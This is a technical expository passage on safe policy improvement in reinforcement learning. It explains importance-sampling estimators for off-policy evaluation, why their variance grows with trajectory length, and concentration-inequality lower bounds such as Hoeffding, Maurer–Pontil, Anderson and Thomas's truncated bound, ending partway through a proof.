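# Safe policy improvement from logged data: confidence bounds, safety tests and Seldonian algorithms

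## Judging a new policy from records of an old one

Safe policy improvement from logged data is a branch of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns from experience how to make sequences of decisions. A learning algorithm uses records of what an existing decision rule did, and how things turned out, to propose a new rule. The field's methods are for deciding whether to adopt the new rule when a trial run would cost too much or hurt someone. They test the new rule on the old records, with a stated limit on the probability that a bad rule passes.

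Online advertising was one of the first test cases. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. On each page view, the advertising system receives 31 numbers that summarise what the company knows about the visitor, and it picks one of two classes of advertisement. Most visitors don't click. Adobe, whose software the site used, had produced a new rule for choosing between the classes with an in-house learning algorithm. In simulations of a million visitors for each rule, the old rule averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor from 20 advertisements and the new rule about 0.086, a gain of roughly an eighth. A company with real visitors would not know the new rule's figure until it had switched.

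The obvious way to test a new policy is to try it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard experiment from their work on advertising in the Bing search engine, in which users are randomly assigned to the old system or the new one and both groups are watched for a couple of months. Every change must be fully implemented before it can be tested, and experiments must share the site's limited traffic. In medicine, a bad trial does more harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral dissertation, considers the treatment of a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already follow some policy, and past cases might suggest a better one, but Thomas would call the new policy safe to deploy only with a high-confidence guarantee that it is at least as good as the current one. Brunskill (2019) gives insulin dosing for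 diabetes as another example in *Lecture 15* of her Stanford course on reinforcement learning.

Comparing averages in the old records is easy but can give the wrong answer. Bottou and colleagues retell a study of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. The doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, a milder condition. Surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Judging the policy "always choose open surgery" requires reweighting the records to match the mix of patients it would apply to. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones, and with that mix the success rates are about 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure. This correction is valid only if stone size was the one factor that influenced both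 the doctors' choices and the outcome. Off-policy evaluation, the estimation of a policy's performance from data that another policy produced, makes the same kind of correction for whole sequences of decisions.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, such as the condition of a patient. A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. Each action is followed by a numerical reward (in the advertising case, 1 for a click and 0 for no click), and the world moves to a new state. The model assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means, and that they are the same at every step and in every run. The learning algorithm is given the resulting states but not the probabilities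 themselves.

One recorded run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, written τ, and T is the greatest length a trajectory can have. In the advertising case a trajectory is the history of one visitor. Its discounted total reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The return R(τ) is this total on a scale from 0 to 1:

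R(τ) = (total − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

With 20 advertisements and no discounting, the total lies between 0 and 20, so a visitor who clicks once has a return of 1/20, or 0.05. The performance of a policy π, written ρ(π), is the expected value of R(τ) when π makes the decisions. The old rule's 0.0765 clicks per visitor correspond to a performance of about 0.0038.

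The behavior policy produced the records. The evaluation policy is the one whose performance the user wants to estimate without running it. The baseline policy is the one in use now, which the user returns to if they find nothing better. The baseline and behavior policies are often the same.

The 31 numbers leave out a good deal about a visitor, but the results of Thomas and his co-authors still hold, because they extend to partially observable processes, where the policy acts on an incomplete observation of the state. The guarantees can fail if the environment changes over time. Thomas gives the example of a bacterium that becomes resistant to a drug after the hospital has collected its data, so the old records make the drug look better than it now is. Every guarantee in this field assumes in some form that future runs will follow the same rules as past ones, and it is only approximate where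 that assumption is only roughly true.

### From an estimate to a lower bound

Importance sampling estimates the new policy's performance from each old trajectory by multiplying the trajectory's return by an importance weight, which compares how probable the recorded actions are under the two policies. The average of these products is correct in expectation, provided that the behavior policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take, but the estimate from any one data set can be far off. In the advertising case, more than nine visitors in ten never click, so most trajectories carry almost no information. Assuming for simplicity that clicks are independent, even a live trial on 1,000 visitors would estimate clicks per visitor with a standard error of about 0.009, nearly as large as the 0.0095 difference between the two rules. Importance weights usually add more noise.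 The estimate will also tend to be too high if an algorithm picked the new policy because it looked good in the same data.

So a careful user asks for a lower confidence bound. Write D for the data set, πe for the evaluation policy and L(D) for the number that some formula produces from the data. L(D) is a 1 − δ confidence lower bound if

Pr( ρ(πe) ≥ L(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the error probability, so δ = 0.05 gives a 95% bound. Computing such a bound from other policies' data is called high-confidence off-policy evaluation (HCOPE).

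Only D is random in this formula. Different visitors would have produced different records and a different value of L(D), but the policy's true performance would have been the same. The 95% therefore describes the procedure. If the data collection were repeated many times, at most about one bound in twenty would be above the true value. Thomas reports that people often misunderstand this point when he presents the work, and he explains it with the example of a researcher who computes 0.8 after an executive asks for a 95% lower bound. The researcher can report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound on the new policy's performance, but should not report that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because once the data are in, 0.8 either is above the true value or isn't. Assigning a probability to the performance itself would require a prior distribution over its possible values,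 which these methods don't use.

The bound also covers only average performance over trajectories, so a policy can pass with a good bound and still do badly for some patients. Brunskill lists performance on a single trajectory as a separate problem. In the unlucky cases where the bound is too high, it doesn't show how far below it the true performance lies. A valid bound can also be useless. Returns are never negative, so zero is a lower bound for every policy at every confidence level, and the difficulty is in getting a bound high enough to act on.

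Thomas built a second advertising simulator from another company's data, and its results show how far a lower bound can fall below an estimate. The current policy got 0.00432 clicks per visit. He used 100,000 trajectories to estimate the new policy's rate at 0.00484, a gain of 12%, and to compute a 95% lower bound of 0.00447, which supports a gain of only about 3%. When he ran the new policy in the simulator, its rate was about 0.00496, nearly 15% better than the old policy's. The caution was unnecessary here, but nobody could have known that from the logged data.

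In the first simulator, the new policy passed by a smaller margin. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, Thomas and colleagues got a 95% lower bound of 0.077 clicks per visitor for the new one, just above the old policy's 0.0765. They thought such a small assured gain might not justify switching, so they collected 3 million more trajectories and got a bound of 0.0803. Collecting more data after seeing the first bound weakens the guarantee somewhat. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high can be as much as 10%. A user who keeps adding data until the bound looks good enough can no longer claim 95% confidence without a correction.

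### The definition of a safe algorithm

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines safety for an algorithm that must find a policy as well as bound its performance. The user chooses a performance floor ρ− and an error probability δ. The algorithm is safe if the probability that it returns a policy with performance below ρ− is at most δ. It may assume only that the environment is a (possibly partially observable) Markov decision process. The guarantee must also hold for any setting of the algorithm's hyperparameters, such as step sizes, which practitioners normally tune by hand. Otherwise the user would have to trust the tuning, and reinforcement learning has a reputation for needing a lot of it. The paper calls an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe except that it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average is exactly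 normally distributed.

A short procedure meets the definition. The user sets δ, often to 0.05, and ρ−, usually to an estimate of the baseline's performance. The algorithm divides the logged trajectories into two parts and uses the first to choose a single candidate policy that seems likely to perform well and pass the test that follows. For each trajectory in the second part, it computes an importance-sampling estimate of the candidate's performance. A concentration inequality, a theorem about how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, converts these estimates into a 1 − δ lower bound on that performance. If the bound is at least ρ−, the algorithm returns the candidate and the user can deploy it. Otherwise, the algorithm returns No Solution Found and the baseline stays in place.

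This procedure is safe because a candidate whose true performance is below ρ− can pass only if its lower bound is at least ρ−, and therefore above its true performance. A valid lower bound exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ. The proof requires that the second part of the data played no role in choosing the candidate. The algorithm can otherwise choose the candidate in any way, so a poor search wastes data and opportunities for improvement but doesn't make the result less safe.

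A safe algorithm returns, with confidence 1 − δ, either No Solution Found or a policy that meets the floor. As Thomas points out, this is weaker than a guarantee that any policy it returns meets the floor with confidence 1 − δ. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data, returns No Solution Found with probability 1 − δ and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy is safe, since it returns a bad policy with probability at most δ. Yet if the user has set ρ− higher than any policy can reach, every policy it returns is bad. Similarly, if δ is 0.05 and an algorithm returns a policy for only one data set in ten, half of the policies it returns can be bad without violating the definition. An algorithm that never returns a policy is also safe, so evaluating a safe algorithm requires measuring how often it finds an improvement, and with how much data.

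### Where the methods come from

Statisticians used importance sampling long before anyone applied it to policies. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) treated off-policy evaluation as a mismatch of distributions, because the data come from the behavior policy rather than the target policy (their name for the evaluation policy). They proved that several estimators converge to the true values as data accumulate, provided the behavior policy gives every action nonzero probability in every state. They also compared estimators on 100 randomly generated decision processes. The convergence results do not bound the error of an estimate from a particular data set.

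The idea of guaranteed improvement comes separately from conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. They showed that each policy change is an improvement with high probability, but they intended the analysis to show how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the problem. When Thomas and colleagues applied it as a practical safeguard to a small grid-world task, a single policy change required more trajectories than they used in their entire experiment.

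Bottou and colleagues combined importance sampling with confidence intervals to estimate how the Bing advertising system would have performed during data collection if its designers had changed part of it. Thomas, who reached a similar approach independently, objects that their intervals are approximate, that their method discards data and that it handles only one behavior policy. He is comparing a rival method with his own, but his objections are specific enough to check. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published an exact bound suited to importance-weighted returns and, in a second paper a few months later, the algorithm that chooses a candidate policy and tests it. In 2019, Thomas and a larger group of co-authors published the Seldonian framework in *Science*. It keeps the held-out test but lets users write their own constraints, of which "no worse than the baseline" is only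 one possibility.

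## Importance sampling and why its estimates vary so much

The 2015 lower bounds use one number for each logged trajectory, its importance-weighted return. Computing it requires the trajectory, the evaluation policy, and the probability the behavior policy gave each action taken. It doesn't require a model of the environment, because the environment's unknown probabilities cancel.

### The importance-weighted return

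Under a policy π, a trajectory τ with states s₁ … s_T, actions a₁ … a_T and rewards r₁ … r_T has probability

Pr(τ|π) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_T|s_T) · p(r_T|s_T, a_T).

The factors written p belong to the environment. In advertising they describe how visitors respond to what they see, and nobody knows them. But they are the same whichever policy makes the choices, so they drop out of the ratio between the trajectory's probabilities under the evaluation policy πe and the behavior policy πb:

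w(τ) = Pr(τ|πe) / Pr(τ|πb) = [πe(a₁|s₁) / πb(a₁|s₁)] · … · [πe(a_T|s_T) / πb(a_T|s_T)].

This ratio is the importance weight, and w(τ)R(τ) is the importance-weighted return. A trajectory that is three times as probable under the evaluation policy as under the behavior policy counts three times. Thomas derives the same result for policies that act on incomplete observations, where the probability of each observation cancels too. An advertising system can record the behavior policy's action probabilities, which form the denominator of the weight, as it runs. A doctor's probability of prescribing a drug usually has to be estimated, which introduces further error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that this probability corresponds to the propensity in causal inference.

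The expected value of the importance-weighted return, over the trajectories that the behavior policy produces, is the performance of the evaluation policy:

E[w(τ)R(τ)] = Σ Pr(τ|πb) · [Pr(τ|πe) / Pr(τ|πb)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ|πe) · R(τ) = ρ(πe).

The average of w(τ)R(τ) over n logged trajectories therefore has expected value ρ(πe) for every n, which makes it an unbiased estimator. It is also consistent, meaning that it converges to ρ(πe) as n grows. Replacing R(τ) by 1 in the same calculation shows that the expected weight is 1.

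### Actions missing from the records

The proof needs a support condition: in every state, the behavior policy must give positive probability to every action that the evaluation policy might take. Without it, the first sum covers only the trajectories that the behavior policy can produce, and the terms Pr(τ|πe)R(τ) for all other trajectories are missing. (Division by zero never occurs, since a trajectory with probability zero never gets into the log.) Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the missing terms can't be negative, and

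E[w(τ)R(τ)] ≤ ρ(πe).

The estimate is then too low on average, so a valid lower bound on its expected value is still a valid lower bound on the policy's performance.

Suppose a hospital has only given a standard drug, which works for 80% of patients, and a proposed policy would give a new drug to 30% of patients at random. Every logged patient has weight 0.7/1, so the importance sampling estimate converges to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The new policy's success rate would be 0.56 if the new drug never worked, so the true rate can't be lower.

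The shortfall can grow quickly with the length of the trajectories. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) considers a deterministic behavior policy and a second policy that departs from it with probability ε at each step. Every logged trajectory of T steps has weight (1 − ε)^T, which is about 0.006 for ε = 0.05 and T = 100, so the resulting lower bound is safe but useless. Reweighting cannot recover information about actions that are absent from the logs, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists this as a limit of importance weighting on logs from deterministic systems.

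### Two actions, twenty steps

Even with full support, the estimates can be very noisy. Suppose a system chooses between two actions at every step. The behavior policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the evaluation policy picks action 1 with probability 0.9. Each logged choice of action 1 multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each choice of action 2 multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average of the two ratios is 1, but the average of their squares is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. After T steps, the largest possible weight is 1.8^T and, because the logged choices are independent, the mean squared weight is 1.64^T. These are about 19 and 12 for T = 5, and about 127,000 and 19,800 for T = 20.

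Most 20-step trajectories have weights close to zero. If the behavior policy took each action ten times, the weight is 1.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.00004. A weight above 1 requires at least 15 choices of action 1. This happens in about 2% of logged trajectories, which account for 99% of the expected total weight. Only about one trajectory in 5,000 has at least 18 choices of action 1, but these account for 68% of the expected total weight.

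Suppose that every return is 1, so that the evaluation policy's performance is 1 and the estimate is the average weight. About four out of five data sets of 1,000 trajectories contain no trajectory with 18 or more choices of action 1. The estimate averages 0.32 across those data sets and about 4 across the others, although no policy can achieve more than 1. The estimator is unbiased because these errors cancel on average over repeated data collection, but a user with only one data set can't average them out.

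The standard error of the estimate from 1,000 trajectories is about 4.4, although performance lies between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take almost 200 million trajectories. Running the evaluation policy itself would give the same standard error with at most 2,500 trajectories, since returns between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

This may not be visible in the data. About 78% of the mean squared weight comes from a single sequence, the one with action 1 at all 20 steps, and the behavior policy produces it about once in a million trajectories. In a data set without that sequence, the sample variance is much smaller than the true variance, so an error bar computed from the sample will usually be far too narrow.

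### Effective sample size

A common summary of the problem is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th trajectory. If k trajectories have equal weight and the rest have none, n_eff is k. More generally, if returns have the same variance whatever the weight, a weighted average of n returns is about as precise as a plain average of n_eff returns.

Because the expected weight is 1, n_eff is close to n divided by the expected squared weight when n is large. In the two-action example, this gives an n_eff of about 84 for 1,000 trajectories of 5 steps. For 20 steps it gives 0.05, although n_eff computed from actual weights can never be less than 1. The two disagree because 1,000 trajectories are too few to include the rare ones with very large weights. Missing these makes the computed n_eff too high, just as it makes the sample variance too low.

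Smaller changes of policy are much cheaper to evaluate. If the evaluation policy picks action 1 with probability 0.55, the mean squared weight after 20 steps is only 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22, and 1,000 trajectories are worth about 820. With probability 0.6 they are worth about 460. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the general version. If no single ratio of action probabilities exceeds C, the error of the estimate from n trajectories is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

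√( C^T · log(1/δ) / n )

for returns between 0 and 1. The factor C^T stays moderate only if C exceeds 1 by an amount of order 1/T, and this restricts the user to policies close to the old one.

A mismatch between the policies can sometimes reduce the variance. In a one-step problem where action 1 earns 0.7 and action 2 earns 0.4, the evaluation policy above earns 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. If the data come from a policy that picks action 1 with probability 0.94 (more exactly 0.63/0.67), the weighted reward is 0.67 whichever action it takes, so one observation gives the exact answer. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea to sequences of decisions and shows that a well-chosen behavior policy can estimate a policy's performance with less data than running the policy itself. The method requires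 control over how the data are collected, which a user with a finished log doesn't have.

### What the weights look like in practice

In his 2015 dissertation, Thomas tested the estimators on a small grid where a program has four possible moves and at most 100 steps to reach a goal worth +10. He used 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moves at random, with performance 0.836, to evaluate a better policy with performance 0.900. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.900, correct to three decimal places, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68. Thomas and colleagues show a similarly long right tail for mountain car, a standard test problem.

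Every estimator failed on another pair of policies on the same grid. On one square, where moving down earns repeated rewards, the old policy moved down with probability 0.34 and the new one with probability 0.993. The new policy produced a single trajectory half the time, but that trajectory's probability under the old policy was 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. It contributed more than half of the estimate's expected value, about 0.97, yet never appeared in the data. The ordinary importance sampling estimate started near zero, jumped when a trajectory with a large weight appeared, and fell again as typical trajectories accumulated.

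The estimators' accuracy also depends on which policy supplied the data. Thomas compared two nearly deterministic policies that preferred the same actions, one slightly more strongly than the other. With data from the less deterministic policy, all the estimators did well, because the trajectories most needed to evaluate the other policy were common in the log. They did badly when the roles were reversed, because the more deterministic policy rarely departed from its preferred actions, and a trajectory with even a few departures received a very large weight.

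### Per-decision importance sampling

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies every reward by the ratios for the whole trajectory, including those for actions taken after the reward arrived. Later actions can't affect an earlier reward, and their ratios average 1 whatever has happened so far, so the user can leave them out. Per-decision importance sampling, which Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced, estimates the expected discounted total by averaging

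w₁ · r₁ + γ · w₂ · r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) · w_T · r_T,

where w_t is now the product of the first t ratios. The user then rescales the result to the 0-to-1 scale. The estimate is still unbiased. In the two-action example, the reward at step 5 of a 20-step trajectory now has a mean squared weight of 12 instead of 19,800. Nothing improves if the only reward comes at the end.

In Thomas's first grid comparison, the per-decision estimates from single trajectories ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6, while the ordinary estimates went up to 68. Much of this improvement comes from the rescaling. Total rewards on the grid can range from −1,000 to 109, so a total of zero becomes a return of about 0.90 after rescaling. The per-decision estimate adds this constant without a weight, whereas ordinary importance sampling multiplies it by the weight.

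The per-decision estimate can give a negative reward an enormous weight. On the grid, Thomas could guarantee only that the estimate would not fall below about −10⁵⁸, which makes it a poor basis for a lower confidence bound. He therefore proposed a normalized version, which subtracts the smallest possible reward from every reward before the weighting and adds the total of these amounts back afterwards. The normalized estimates are never negative, and they are unbiased unless full support is missing, in which case they are too low on average, like those of ordinary importance sampling. But the weights again multiply the constant, and the largest estimate in the grid comparison rose to 60.

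### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalized, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The result is a weighted average of observed returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1. In the two-action example with every return equal to 1, it gives exactly 1 for every data set.

Weighted importance sampling is biased. With a single trajectory the weight cancels and the estimate is the observed return, which is an unbiased estimate of the old policy's performance, not the new one's. If the support condition holds, the average weight approaches 1 as the data grow and the estimate converges to the new policy's performance, so it is consistent. In most of Thomas's comparisons its mean squared error was several orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary importance sampling. For the pair of policies on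 which every estimator failed, however, the estimate began near the old policy's 0.90 and had moved little towards the new policy's 0.97 after 4 million trajectories, so a user who trusted it would have concluded that the two policies were about equally good.

Missing actions are more harmful in weighted importance sampling than in ordinary importance sampling. In the hospital example, every patient has the same weight, so the weights cancel and the weighted estimate converges to 0.8, as if the new drug worked as well as the standard one. If the new drug never works, the true rate is 0.56.

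Users can also normalize the importance weights separately at each time step. Precup published a weighted per-decision formula in 2000, but Thomas showed that it is not consistent. If the two policies are identical, all rewards are non-negative and there is no discounting, it converges to the performance divided by the number of steps. Thomas's corrected version had a quarter of the mean squared error of trajectory-wise weighting in a test where rewards came throughout long trajectories.

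Weighted estimators are still widely used. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) describes the weighted form as the usual choice, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) applies both the trajectory-wise and step-wise forms to treatment policies for intensive-care patients.

### The doubly robust estimator

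Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the rewards and use importance sampling only to correct the prediction. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this idea from one-step problems to sequences. Their estimator needs a learned value function Q̂(s, a), which predicts the discounted total reward after taking action a in state s and following the evaluation policy from then on. Averaging Q̂ over the evaluation policy's actions gives V̂(s), the predicted total from state s. The estimate for one trajectory works backwards from the last step, starting with DR_{T+1} = 0:

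DR_t = V̂(s_t) + [πe(a_t|s_t) / πb(a_t|s_t)] · ( r_t + γ · DR_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ).

DR₁ is the estimate for the whole trajectory. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

The one-step problem with rewards 0.7 and 0.4 illustrates the correction. With data from the uniform behavior policy, ordinary importance sampling gives 1.8 × 0.7 = 1.26 when the logged action is 1 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 when it is 2. If a rough model predicts rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, V̂ is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.59 + 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.77 for action 1 and 0.59 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.57 for action 2. Both methods average 0.67, the correct value, but the doubly robust estimates are much closer together, even though the model's predictions are wrong for both actions.

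The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate Q̂ is, as long as Q̂ and the evaluation policy come from data other than the trajectories being averaged. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li also fit Q̂ on each half of the data, apply it to the other half and average the two results. The name "doubly robust" comes from settings where the analyst must also estimate the behavior probabilities. In those settings, the estimate is asymptotically unbiased if either the model of those probabilities or the reward model is correctly specified.

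Without full support, the estimate uses the model's predictions for actions that never occur in the log. If those predictions are too high, the estimate can be too high on average, so a lower bound computed from it may be invalid even where a bound based on ordinary importance sampling would hold.

In 2016 experiments on a 100-step mountain-car task, the doubly robust estimator had a lower error than both weighted and unweighted step-wise importance sampling for all four evaluation policies. On a sailing task, weighted importance sampling matched the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

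A good model can't remove all the variance. Even a perfect Q̂ corrects only for the randomness in the behavior policy's choices of action, and leaves the randomness in rewards and state transitions. Jiang and Li proved that part of this is unavoidable. If the analyst assumes nothing about which histories lead to the same future, the variance of any unbiased estimate from one trajectory is at least

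Σ_t E[ w_{t−1}² · Var(V(s_t)) ],

where V(s_t) is the true expected future reward from s_t, the variance is over the randomness of the latest transition, and the sum also includes the final outcome. Suppose the only reward in the 20-step example is a fair coin flip at the end. The bound is then 19,800 × 0.25, or about 4,950, which for 1,000 trajectories means a standard error of at least 2.2. To do better, an estimator must accept bias or use further assumptions.

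Standard confidence bounds apply directly to averages of independent terms that each have the right expected value. Ordinary and per-decision importance sampling produce such averages, as does the doubly robust estimator when Q̂ is estimated from a separate part of the data. Weighted importance sampling needs different bounds because its terms share a denominator and its estimate is biased for finite data.

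### Long trajectories

Jiang and Xie note that weighted and doubly robust estimators have the same exponential dependence on trajectory length in general. They illustrate how this wastes data with a problem that should be easy, which has one state and two actions, and a behavior policy that chooses at random. A thousand 20-step trajectories contain about 10,000 examples of each action, enough to estimate its average reward to within about 0.01. Those two averages are enough to work out the performance of any policy. Importance sampling still fails for policies far from random, because it treats every sequence of 20 actions as a separate case.

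Marginal importance sampling uses this structure. It weights each reward by how often the evaluation policy visits that state and takes that action, relative to how often this happens in the data. In the one-state example, these weights are 1.8 and 0.2 however long the trajectory is. The coverage condition is also weaker, since the data only need to contain the state-action pairs that the evaluation policy visits, not its whole trajectories. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) relies on this method. But the visit frequencies depend on the unknown environment, so the user has to estimate the weights, and the method loses the cancellation that made ordinary importance sampling free of modelling errors.

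The method also needs records of every part of the state that affects the future. The 31 numbers recorded about an advertising visitor, for example, may not include all of them. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that when such records are missing, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, generally grows exponentially with the horizon.

Recent experiments are consistent with the theory. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested step-wise importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator on simulated robot-control tasks of up to 1,000 steps. Both gave unreliable estimates, even though 90% of the actions in the data came from the evaluation policy. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the importance-sampling values often became too large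 for the computer's number format, especially when the variance calculation squared them. Storing their logarithms would avoid the overflow, but the paper argues that by that point the variance is so large that any conclusion deserves great skepticism.

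## Lower confidence bounds for importance-sampling estimates

A log of n trajectories gives n importance-weighted returns, X₁, …, X_n. They are independent and never negative, and each has an expected value of at most μ, the performance of the evaluation policy (exactly μ if the log covers every action that policy might take). A concentration inequality gives a margin to subtract from their average X̄ to get a lower confidence bound on μ.

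In most inequalities the margin depends on b, the largest value an importance-weighted return could take, and b can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues calculated b for a simplified mountain-car task of only 20 steps. They searched for the state and action with the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Without special knowledge of the task, they had to assume that ratio could occur at every step of a trajectory with a return of 1, which put b at about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The largest importance-weighted return they saw in 100,000 trajectories was about 316.

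### Three classical inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, uses only the average and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin is proportional to b and shrinks only with the square root of n. It has to be wide because the inequality must hold even for distributions in which a single extreme trajectory could distort the average. With b at 2.5 billion, one trajectory at the maximum would raise the average of 100,000 values by 25,000. Reducing the margin to 0.1 at 95% confidence would take about 9 × 10²⁰ trajectories.

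A bound can do better if it also uses the variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − √( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. The range b now appears in a term that shrinks with n instead of √n. Their proof starts from an older result, Bennett's inequality, whose margin is √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + b ln(1/δ)/(3n). The user can't compute it because it contains the true variance σ². They therefore prove a second inequality, by which σ exceeds √V by more than b√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. Allowing each of the two inequalities to fail with probability δ/2 changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ), and substituting the second into the first adds at most 2b ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) to the margin. Together with the 1/3 from Bennett's inequality, this makes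 the factor 7/3.

Six-sevenths of the last term is therefore there because the variance is unknown. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that using an estimated variance loosens the bound relatively little overall, which is fair for its setting of values between 0 and 1. With a b in the billions, that loosening accounts for almost the whole margin. But the user can't drop the term. In the two-action example with 20 steps, most of the variance comes from a sequence of actions that occurs about once in a million trajectories, so V is usually far too small. The last term, which is about 1,100 for a data set of 1,000 such trajectories, keeps the bound valid anyway.

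Importance-sampling bounds are generally of either Hoeffding or Bernstein type. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes Hoeffding-type bounds as depending on the worst-case weight and Bernstein-type bounds as depending on the mean squared weight.

Anderson's inequality, from 1969, doesn't use b at all. Sort the values so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ z_n, and set z₀ = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

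μ ≥ z_n − Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} (z_{i+1} − z_i) · min{ 1, i/n + ε }, where ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The bound is the sample average after the largest εn values are set to zero. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0136, so the 136 largest values become zero. The bound follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed share of values at or below x can be from the true probability, simultaneously for every threshold x. In the worst case the inequality allows, a share ε of the sample consists of excess large values, and the bound assumes they should all have been zeros. Values larger than any in the sample could only raise the mean, so a lower bound can ignore them.

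Anderson's margin is at most ε times the largest observation. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) gives a version for one-sided bounds that replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) and is valid for δ up to 0.5. With that constant, Hoeffding's margin equals ε times b. Since no observation exceeds b, Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's.

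Neither Anderson's bound nor Maurer and Pontil's is always better. For values uniform between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the one-sided version of Anderson's inequality subtracts about 0.115 from the average of 100 values, and Maurer and Pontil's subtracts about 0.165. With 10,000 values, Anderson's subtracts 0.0122 and Maurer and Pontil's subtracts 0.0087. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) finds Anderson's bound much tighter in practice unless the variance is tiny compared with the range and the sample is large enough. It also derives a new bound that is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. The two bounds are the same when only one end of the range is known, so the new one probably helps little with importance-weighted returns, for which b is nearly useless.

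Anderson's inequality also requires identically distributed values, which restricts it to logs from a single behavior policy. Hoeffding's inequality and the Maurer and Pontil inequality require only independence. A company that has changed its advertising policy several times would have to discard all but one period's data to use Anderson's inequality.

### The truncated bound

Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that, like Anderson's, doesn't depend on b, but that uses the variance and accepts data from several policies. Their Theorem 1 gets there by truncating large values. The user fixes a threshold c > 0 and replaces every value above c by c:

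Y_i = min{ X_i, c }.

With Ȳ for the average of the truncated values and V_Y for their sample variance, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V_Y · ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

This is Maurer and Pontil's bound with c in place of b. The proof is short.

1. Y_i is never larger than X_i, so E[Y_i] ≤ E[X_i] ≤ μ. A lower bound on the average expected value of the Y's is therefore also a lower bound on μ.
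2. Let Z_i = Y_i/c. Because X_i is never negative and Y_i is at most c, Z_i lies between 0 and 1, and so does 1 − Z_i.
3. Maurer and Pontil state their theorem as an upper bound on the mean of independent values between 0 and 1. Applied to the values 1 − Z_i, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, E[1 − Z̄] ≤ 1 − Z̄ + √( 2V_Z ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). The sample variance V_Z is the same for Z_i and 1 − Z_i.
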